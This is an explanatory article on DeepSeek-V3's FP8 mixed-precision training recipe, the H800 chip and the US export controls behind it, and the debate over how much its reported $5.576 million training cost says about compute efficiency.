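# DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training and the debate over compute efficiency

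## What DeepSeek reported in December 2024

On December 26, 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language model DeepSeek-V3 along with the detailed *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Two claims in the report drew attention well beyond the people who train such models. The first was that DeepSeek had done most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, a family of number formats that use 8 bits per number, when large training runs usually used 16. DeepSeek wrote that it had validated FP8 training "for the first time" on an extremely large model. The second claim was that the full training cost $5.576 million.

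The United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly on the theory that a country without them would struggle to train the best models. Both the US and the European Union had also tied legal duties to the amount of computing used to train a model. A strong, cheap model from a company subject to the chip restrictions seemed to undermine both policies, or at least to require an explanation from their defenders.

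People compared DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that summer. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train its model, while DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million on about the same amount of text. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. Willison also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who remarked that this level of capability was supposed to take clusters of closer to 16,000.

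### The model and its compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads and predicts. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which is the main reason training took relatively little compute.

In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all of each layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the largest part of most layers with many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The router and experts are trained together, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects. In DeepSeek-V3, each MoE layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from and one more that handles every token. The router picks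 8, so each token passes through 9 of the layer's 257 experts.

The skipped experts must stay in memory because the next token may need them. The model's memory needs therefore depend on its total of 671 billion parameters, while the arithmetic for each token depends on the 37 billion that are active. A headline that gives only the total makes the training look far more expensive than it was, and giving only the active count wrongly makes the model look small enough for a single chip.

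A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind described below. Researchers at OpenAI set out the usual rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these come from the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction and each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. It takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*, 2025). A gradient measures how much the error would change if a number changed slightly.

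For a mixture-of-experts model the parameters to count are the active ones, a substitution that *Hugging Carbon* (2026) makes explicit. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Put the full 671 billion into the same formula and the answer is about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too high.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives the training compute as about 250 billion FLOP per token, where the rule gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the paper's figure comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule's estimate is probably lower because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. An error of 10 or 15 percent is small for this kind of estimate. On the same accounting, the paper puts Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, at 2,448 billion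 FLOP per token, nearly ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

None of these counts depends on how many bits each number takes up. An 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one each count as one FLOP. The mixture-of-experts design reduced the number of operations, while FP8 made each operation faster without changing how many there were. People arguing about DeepSeek's efficiency often confused these two savings.

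### Eight-bit numbers

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation in binary. Scientific notation writes −6,200 as −6.2 × 10³, with a sign, leading digits and a power of ten. Floating point uses a power of two instead. One bit holds the sign. A group of bits called the exponent holds the power of two and determines the format's range, which is how large or small a number it can represent. The remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the leading digits and determine the precision, which is how finely the format can distinguish neighboring numbers.

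FP32, the long-standing 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, the 16-bit format usually used for large models when DeepSeek built V3, keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to 7 bits. It covers about the same range as FP32 but with much less precision, a loss neural networks tolerate well.

Eight bits are too few to keep the range and sacrifice only precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), by engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed two formats that divide the bits differently between range and precision. They are called E5M2 and E4M3, after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The last column of the table shows π rounded to the nearest number each format can hold.

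| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3.0 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |

E4M3 is the FP8 format relevant to DeepSeek-V3. Its largest value is 448, or 1.75 × 2⁸. From 256 up to that maximum, it can represent only 256, 288, 320, 352, 384, 416 and 448, so 300 rounds to 288. The steps are smaller for smaller numbers, but the relative error from rounding can still reach about 6 percent, compared with less than half a percent in BF16. The smallest positive value is 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, and anything much smaller rounds to zero.

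That would make training fail if the format were used without adjustment, since many of the numbers involved are tiny. The standard remedy is a scaling factor. For example, if a tensor (an array of numbers) holds values around 0.0001, converting them directly to E4M3 turns them all into zero. If the software first multiplies them by a million, they become values around 100, which are well inside the range. It then divides the result by a million after the matrix multiplication. Scaling fixes the range problem only when the numbers that share a factor are of roughly similar size, and it does not improve precision.

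Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for a model's weights (most of its parameters) and activations (the intermediate results computed as a token passes through the model). They recommended E5M2 for gradients, which vary more widely in size and need its greater range. DeepSeek used E4M3 for everything it converted to FP8, including gradients, and used finer-grained scaling to compensate for its narrower range.

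The advantage of FP8 is that each number takes half the memory of a BF16 number and half the time to send between chips. Chips with the right circuits, including DeepSeek's, can also multiply FP8 numbers up to twice as fast. These are the maximum gains. DeepSeek used a mixed-precision scheme that runs the compute-heavy multiplications in FP8 and keeps the sensitive steps in higher precision, so only part of the work benefits.

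The phrase "for the first time" also needs qualifying. The 2022 paper had already covered language models of up to 175 billion parameters, although it only simulated FP8 by rounding values to 8 bits and doing the arithmetic in a wider format. Nvidia's software had also supported real FP8 training for some time before V3, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They make a narrower claim than the technical report does, saying that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3. Closed laboratories may have done so without disclosing it.

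### The price

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by adding up the GPU-hours it reported for each stage of the run and multiplying the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

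Pre-training is the stage in which the model learns to predict those 14.8 trillion tokens. It took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Context extension, further training that lets the model handle longer texts, took the equivalent of two and a half days on the same cluster. Post-training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own output. It took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster. Pre-training therefore accounts for nearly all the cost in this table and is the best place to start checking the total.

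DeepSeek measured the GPU hours but assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. At $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million. Rent also differs from the cost of buying, housing and powering the machines.

DeepSeek stated in the technical report that the figure covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. An ablation experiment is a training run with one component removed or changed to see how much that component matters, and a laboratory may do many of them before it commits to a final design. The exclusion appears beside the number in the report, but people who repeated the number mostly left it out. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned readers against taking the cost of the last run as the cost of a frontier model, an argument that went on for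 months.

### The H800

The chip behind those GPU-hours was the H800, and it exists because of an American regulation. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's export control agency released a rule that required a license to sell certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined those chips by a pair of tests, and a chip had to meet both:

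- The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, comes to 4,800 or more. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second just qualifies.

The chip entry took effect on October 21, 2022. Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and the H100, met both tests. A chip that failed either test needed no license under this entry, so Nvidia made versions that failed the one about links. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, describes how the company altered both processors and renamed them the A800 and the H800 for Chinese buyers.

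Zhao and colleagues report that the H800's NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. Nvidia also reduced performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for language models. The H800 is still fast at the arithmetic language models depend on. Utilization figures in the same paper imply a peak of about 988 trillion BF16 operations per second, which gives a score of roughly 15,800 on the rule's second test, more than three times the limit.

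DeepSeek's chips could calculate at full speed but exchange data with each other at less than half speed. This is awkward for a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts are spread over many chips and every token has to travel to the ones the router picked. Connections between servers are slower still, by a factor of about four, so the engineers restricted the router to choosing each token's eight experts from at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, then uses NVLink to reach the experts' chips. On each chip, up to 20 of the processor blocks that could have been doing arithmetic handled communication instead.

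Buyers could get H800s without a license for only a short time. On October 17, 2023, the US government announced a revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test. A data-center chip that scored 4,800 or more on performance now needed a license regardless of its link speed. A second criterion covered less powerful chips with high performance for their area, so that buyers could not simply combine more of them. The agency said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models, a description that fits the H800. Nvidia (2023) named the H800 among the affected products in a securities filing the same day.

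The revision appeared in the Federal Register on October 25 and was due to take effect on November 17. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the government told Nvidia on October 23 that the controls already applied to its most powerful data-center chips, including the H800. The license requirement covered exports and transfers but did not require Chinese companies to give up chips they already had. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek published its report on a model trained on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected up to 16,384 GPUs; Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller number to "policy and regulatory constraints."

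## How the FP8 training worked and how far it was validated

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in its linear layers, which multiply incoming activations by a matrix of weights. Training requires three matrix multiplications for each linear layer, and DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. The first, in the forward pass, produces the layer's output. The other two, in the backward pass, produce the gradients for the layer's inputs and weights.

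Only the inputs to those multiplications are 8-bit. The outputs are in BF16 or FP32, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists several parts of the model that never use FP8.

| Part of the training | Format |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the three multiplications | FP8 |
| Embeddings, output head, expert gating, normalization, attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |
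| The optimizer's running averages | BF16 |
| Activations on their way to the experts | FP8 |
| The experts' results on their way back | BF16 |

The embeddings turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the output head turns the final list into a prediction. In gating, the router scores the experts, and normalization rescales activations between layers. Some of these steps go wrong easily at low precision, and others take so little time that speeding them up would gain almost nothing.

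A model cannot train in FP8 alone because rounding would erase small weight updates. The next E4M3 number above 1.0 is 1.125, so if a training step adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0, however many times the step is repeated. The optimizer, the software that applies the updates, therefore keeps a master copy of each weight in FP32, where small changes can add up. The multiplications use 8-bit copies.

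### A scaling factor for every small group

The usual practice was to scale a whole tensor by one factor, chosen so that its largest value maps to the format's maximum of 448. A single outlier then determines how accurately every other value is stored.

If a tensor's largest value is 1,000, its scaling factor is 448 / 1,000 = 0.448. A value of 0.002 in the same tensor then becomes about 0.0009, which rounds to zero because it is less than half of E4M3's smallest positive value (about 0.00195).

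If the same 0.002 is in a small group whose largest value is 0.01, the factor becomes 448 / 0.01 = 44,800, and 0.002 becomes 89.6. The nearest E4M3 numbers are 88 and 96, so it rounds to 88. Dividing by 44,800 gives 0.00196, an error of about 2 percent.

DeepSeek divided activations into 1×128 tiles, each holding 128 neighboring numbers from one token, and weights into 128×128 blocks. Each tile or block has its own scaling factor. An outlier can still cause small values in its own tile to round to zero, but it doesn't affect the other tiles, and each token's activations at a given layer fill more than 50 tiles.

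DeepSeek also computed each scaling factor from the largest value in the current group. Earlier FP8 software often used delayed scaling, which sets the factor from the largest values in previous training steps. That avoids an extra pass through the data, but it fails when a value jumps far above recent values.

### Adding up the products

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. DeepSeek found that the H800's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits while adding, compared with 24 significant bits in FP32. Between 8,192 and 16,384, 14 bits can represent only whole numbers. If the running total is 10,000 and the next product is 0.9, the total stays at 10,000, because the chip cuts off the extra digits. In DeepSeek's test on two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached nearly 2 percent.

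DeepSeek's workaround was to have the software copy the partial sum, after every 128 products, from the chip's matrix circuits to its general-purpose circuits, which add it to a running total in FP32. Because 128 is also the width of a scaling group, the software can undo the scaling in the same step. The copying takes time, but the H800 can keep two sets of multiplications in progress, so one continues while the other's sums are copied. DeepSeek found 128 to be the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without much slowdown.

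The report calls this a compromise forced by a hardware deficiency. Zhao and colleagues later asked chipmakers for more precise addition and built-in support for scaling in small groups. They cited Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H800's, as an example of such scaling support.

### The tests against BF16

To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. One model had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss.

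DeepSeek described this difference as "well within the acceptable range of training randomness." That is plausible, since two runs that differ only in their random starting values also end with slightly different losses. But DeepSeek published no repeated BF16 runs to show how large that variation is. Random variation can also raise or lower the loss, while damage from rounding would consistently make the model worse.

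Scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, give a sense of what 0.25 percent is worth. In the OpenAI paper behind the 6-FLOP rule, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.05. Making up a 0.25 percent gap would then take

1.0025^(1/0.05) = 1.0025²⁰ ≈ 1.05

times the compute, or 5 percent more. This is probably too low for a model as large as V3. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" law adds a floor that the loss cannot go below, so only the part above the floor responds to extra compute. With V3's active parameters and token count, it gives an answer of around 17 percent. Both laws come from dense models, so neither number is precise. And 0.25 percent was the upper limit in DeepSeek's tests; the real penalty could be much smaller, or zero.

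The backward pass needs activations and their gradients in 128×1 tiles instead of 1×128 tiles, so the software has to regroup and rescale them. Square blocks would be simpler because they work in both directions. In a third experiment, DeepSeek used square blocks for the multiplication that computes input gradients, on a model of about 16 billion parameters trained for around 300 billion tokens. The model diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling. DeepSeek hypothesizes that this happened because gradients differ enormously from one token to another. A square block puts 128 tokens under one scaling factor, so a few tokens with huge gradients can make the rest too small to represent accurately.

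This failure is some of the most useful evidence in the report because it shows that the 8-bit format alone did not determine whether training worked. The failed run used the same format as the successful ones but grouped one set of numbers differently. DeepSeek-V3 therefore supports a particular FP8 recipe rather than FP8 training in general.

DeepSeek then trained the full model and reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks, in which engineers restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, during the entire run. That is good evidence that the recipe is stable at 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. It is much weaker evidence that FP8 did not reduce accuracy, because there is no 671-billion-parameter model trained the same way in BF16 to compare it with. A second pre-training run would have added at least $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Zhao and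 colleagues say that exhaustive tests at full scale were too expensive, so the team tested each technique on small models before combining them in one large run. By their figures for compute per token, the 230-billion-parameter test used about 4 percent of the final model's compute. The claim that FP8 barely reduced accuracy at full scale is extrapolated from that test.

### Failures that take time to appear

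Extrapolating is risky because some FP8 problems appear only late in training. Three months before V3 came out, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in both FP8 and BF16 in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*. The FP8 run looked normal for the first 200 billion tokens, but then its loss rose sharply while the BF16 run continued normally. Earlier FP8 tests had stopped at about 100 billion tokens, too soon to see this.

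Fishman and colleagues traced the problem to SwiGLU, a component of many language models, including DeepSeek-V3. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged, and multiplies the two. The product usually stays moderate while the two sets of weights differ, but if they point in the same direction, doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, training pushes the two sets into alignment, and they observed this between about 125 and 210 billion tokens. The alignment caused sudden, enormous activations that delayed scaling could not predict.

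Keeping SwiGLU's output in BF16 prevented the divergence. A modified version, Smooth-SwiGLU, also prevented it by giving each channel its own scaling factor before rounding and removing the factor after the next linear layer. Fishman and colleagues used Smooth-SwiGLU to train the model in FP8 on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the results were on par with BF16.

DeepSeek was fairly well protected against this failure because both of its comparisons ran several times longer than 200 billion tokens and it did not use delayed scaling. But the final run used 11 times as many tokens as the longer comparison. If some other problem slowly degraded the model after 5 trillion tokens without causing a visible spike, nothing DeepSeek published would reveal it.

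### Was it the first?

Thirteen months before V3, the American company Inflection AI announced a model trained in FP8 with about three times as much compute. *Inflection-2* (2023) gives the details in a single sentence, which lists 5,000 H100 GPUs, "fp8 mixed precision" and about 10²⁵ FLOP. If DeepSeek's "for the first time" means the first very large model trained with FP8, Inflection-2 is a strong counterexample.

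DeepSeek's claim depends on what "validate" means. In its announcement, Inflection reported using FP8 but did not explain which operations used it, how the scaling worked or how the model compared with a BF16 version. DeepSeek published the recipe, two accuracy comparisons, a failed variant and the finished model's weights. If publishing this evidence counts as validation, the claim mostly holds up, though the accuracy comparisons stopped at 230 billion parameters and most readers would take "extremely large-scale" to mean V3 itself. The 2025 claim from Zhao and colleagues is easier to defend because it covers only open-source models.

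*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), in a version revised after V3's release, treats DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods had not been stable enough to be economical, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had little reason to write it. None of the earlier work the paper cites had used scaling groups as small as 128. The paper also calls for rigorous tests of whether new FP8 methods match BF16, since a method may work only for the model designs and settings its developers tried. DeepSeek's two test models resembled its previous generation, DeepSeek-V2, so they do not show whether its method would match BF16 with other designs and settings.

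### FP8 after DeepSeek-V3

Other teams' experience in 2025 supports the view that the details matter. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open-model project that switched an 8-billion-parameter model from BF16 to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using Nvidia's standard software. Training sped up by 26 percent, and the loss rose only slightly at first. After 300 billion more tokens, the loss rose substantially and the team went back to BF16. The software computed its scaling factors from current data, as DeepSeek's did, so avoiding delayed scaling is not enough by itself to prevent such a rise.

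Researchers from the same project then changed the model instead of the scaling, rearranging the normalization steps so that large outliers rarely formed. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* reports that this allowed every matrix multiplication in the model's main blocks to run in FP8, including those in attention, which DeepSeek had kept in higher precision. The resulting models matched BF16 models on downstream tasks. *μnit Scaling* (2025) also redesigned the model, so that it could use fixed scaling factors instead of computing them during training. Quality held at sizes up to 13 billion parameters, the largest tested, while a conventional model of that size failed to converge in FP8. Training ran 25 to 33 percent faster than in BF16, which would more than offset a 0.25 percent loss gap, even by the 17 percent estimate.

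DeepSeek itself very probably used FP8 again to pre-train V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The training system builds on V3's, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the versions saved before post-training as mixed FP8.

V4 also uses 4-bit numbers (FP4), but DeepSeek added these during post-training, and they mainly make the finished model more efficient to run. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, which exposes a model to rounding so that it can adapt. The software rounds the experts' master weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplications. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing, because FP8's two extra exponent bits can absorb the differences between the FP4 groups' scaling factors. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training system unchanged.

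V4's pre-training was less stable than V3's. The loss spiked repeatedly, and rollbacks helped only temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* links the spikes to outliers in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One of the two remedies was to cap the values inside SwiGLU. Nobody has shown that FP8 contributed to the spikes, but V3's smooth run did not guarantee that V4's would be smooth too.

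### Training in 4 bits

By 2026, Nvidia had moved most of the multiplications in a very large pre-training run to 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, that is about twice V3's compute. The format, NVFP4, can represent only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, so it depends on scaling even more than FP8 does. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that NVFP4 uses groups of 16 numbers, each with an 8-bit factor, plus an FP32 factor for the whole tensor. This extends DeepSeek's idea of scaling small groups, on chips that support it directly. Nvidia still kept the last 15 percent of the network and several sensitive parts in higher precision.

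Nvidia also found a way to check a large run that uses less compute. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, it took a saved copy of the model, switched everything to BF16 and trained the copy for another 74 billion tokens alongside the 4-bit original. This measures the gap between the two at full size, which DeepSeek never did for V3, but it cannot show how a model trained in BF16 from the beginning would have turned out. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) made direct comparisons on two smaller models.

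| Format | Model | Training tokens | Loss gap to BF16 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 16B mixture of experts | 1.33 trillion | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| FP8 | 230B mixture of experts | about 0.9 trillion | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| NVFP4 | 550B mixture of experts | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average, in branches | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| NVFP4 | 30B mixture of experts | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* |
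| NVFP4 | 8B dense | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* |

Four-bit training still seems to lose more accuracy than FP8 training. Under the OpenAI scaling law, closing a 1.2 percent gap in loss would take about 27 percent more compute, and closing a 0.4 percent gap would take about 8 percent more. Nvidia's gap was smaller on its largest model than on its smaller ones, which is encouraging for using four-bit training at scale.

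The Nemotron run diverged twice, and the 4-bit multiplications do not seem to have caused either divergence. The first came at about 8 trillion tokens, after engineers had started accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Some contributions were so small next to the running total that adding them in BF16 left it unchanged. Going back to FP32, which DeepSeek had used for accumulating gradients in V3, fixed the problem. The second divergence began around 16 trillion tokens, and switching the whole model to BF16 did not stop it. Nvidia never found the cause. It went back to a copy of the model from about 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

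## What the $5.6 million figure says about efficiency

### Three readings of the price

The day after DeepSeek-V3's weights appeared, Willison concluded in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, at least by 2024 standards. Karpathy was nearly as impressed, provided the model held up in everyday use. DeepSeek's prices also suggested efficiency. It planned to charge $1.10 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had comparable benchmark scores.

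Investors reacted a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and on January 27 Nvidia lost about half a trillion dollars of market value, roughly 17 percent. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) argues that the V3 cost table played a key role in the panic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had talked of models in training that cost closer to $1 billion. Neither executive had explained what those sums included, but if DeepSeek needed only a twentieth of the smaller one, perhaps the industry had ordered far too many chips. Lyons adds that quoting large costs helps American labs that are raising money, and that a self-funded lab with restricted access to chips has reason to quote small ones.

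Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $6 million figure but denied that it was a break with the past. Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, by a guessed factor of about four, and that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve." The difference this time was that a Chinese company reached that point first.

Others objected to how people used the number. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called it "deceptive" to price a model by the rental cost of its final training run. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), compared this to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

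None of these people accused DeepSeek of making up the final-run figure. Plenty of others did, so that is the place to start.

### Is the number credible?

DeepSeek's 2025 hardware paper contains enough detail to rebuild the bill. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. For the full 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

14.8 trillion ÷ 272.8 billion per day ≈ 54.3 days

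54.3 days × 24 hours × 2,048 chips ≈ 2.67 million GPU-hours

The technical report gave 2.664 million. The paper's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token allows a second calculation:

250 billion × 272.8 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip

This matches the training speed reported in the paper, which works out to a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 39 percent. MFU is the number of useful operations a training run performs per second, as a share of the chips' stated peak. DeepSeek calculated it using the BF16 peak, although much of the work ran in FP8.

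DeepSeek's figures agree with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is not an independent check. Better evidence comes from other teams that have run V3's design on similar chips. Nvidia's engineers timed it on 1,024 H100s for *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *FP8-Flow-MoE*, timed it on 256 chips of the same generation at Zhejiang Lab in China. The last two columns of the table apply each team's speed to 14.8 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

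| Team | Tokens per second per chip | GPU-hours needed | Pre-training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,542 | 2.67 million | $5.3 million |
| Nvidia | 1,412 | 2.91 million | $5.8 million |
| Zhejiang Lab (fastest setup) | 1,193 | 3.45 million | $6.9 million |

Nvidia had the advantage over DeepSeek of full-speed links between chips and a benchmark that forced the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. The Zhejiang team was at a disadvantage because it switched off the overlapping of communication with computation that DeepSeek relied on. Nobody outside DeepSeek has reproduced its exact speed on H800s. Still, if DeepSeek had only matched the slower of these two teams, its training would have cost about $1.6 million more, which would hardly have changed the conclusion about its efficiency.

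Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, finding no evidence of underreporting. It estimated that DeepSeek got only 23 percent of its chips' FP8 peak, assuming a slower version of the H800. For the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the share is about 20 percent. The author thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much, which was due to communication between servers. Sending every token to its experts once over the slow network between servers would have taken more than 11 days, and training needs several such exchanges in each direction. Without DeepSeek's methods for shortening these exchanges and overlapping them with computation, they alone could have taken longer than the actual run.

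As Amodei notes in a footnote, anyone can check the model's size from the published weights, but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. Even if DeepSeek used twice as many tokens as it reported, pre-training would have cost less than $11 million.

### What the final run leaves out

The $5.6 million figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Nathan Lambert estimates in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the pre-training experiments used two to four times the final run's compute. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training recipe for a single release, Tülu 3.

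| What is counted | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at $2 |
| Final run and pre-training experiments | $17–28 million | Interconnects' multiples, at $2 |
| One year of running DeepSeek | about $500 million | Interconnects |
| Servers, for all purposes | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
| Operating those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

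The bottom two rows are based on the belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and H20s, a weaker model made for China. Patel and colleagues took these numbers from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. Amodei repeated the total, warning that it might be wrong, and priced the chips at about $1 billion, so his estimate is not independent evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

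The $1.6 billion figure overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The 2,048 chips in the final run would have cost about $61 million at the $30,000 apiece that Interconnects assumes for an H100, and V3's pre-training used them for less than two months. The larger sums still show that a startup with only $6 million could not have produced the model.

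In September 2025, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the supplement to DeepSeek's peer-reviewed *Nature* paper put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 12 days on those chips.

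The $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed for training R1 is well below Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million. The disclosure also counts against the suspicion of Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek had withheld R1's compute because the number would reveal more chips than it admitted to having. If the figure is right, R1's training needed only a quarter as many chips as V3's. ITPro repeated the earlier confusion about costs by comparing the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast that a new model might one day cost $100 billion, although the $294,000 covered only adding reasoning to a model that DeepSeek already had.

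### Where the saving came from

Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11.6 times what V3's pre-training took. Most of that gap is due to sparsity, since V3 uses only a few of its experts for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Llama needs 9.8 times as many FLOP per token as V3. Meta also trained on slightly more text, about 15 trillion tokens, which brings the ratio of total operations to 9.9. DeepSeek therefore got about 1.17 times as many operations out of each GPU-hour (11.6 divided by 9.9).

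That last factor combines the speed gained from FP8 and careful scheduling with the speed lost to slow links and constant traffic between experts. Isolating FP8's contribution would require a BF16 version of the same run, which does not exist. The next best option is to estimate it from speed-ups that other teams have measured.

Nvidia's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* describes how Domyn, an Italian company, trained a 355-billion-parameter model on 2,880 H100s. Switching from BF16 to FP8 made each training step 1.15 times as fast, and Nvidia thought further tuning could increase the speedup. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by 7 to 22 percent on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In one test of the 7-billion-parameter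 model, the backward pass took 39 percent less time in FP8, but the forward pass took 31 percent more.

The table applies such measurements to V3's $5.3 million pre-training cost. The resulting costs are estimates based on other systems, and none comes from DeepSeek.

| Where the speed-up was measured | FP8 speed relative to BF16 | V3's pre-training if done in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| V3's design, H100-generation chips, standard FP8 recipe | 0.96–1.03× | $5.1–5.5 million |
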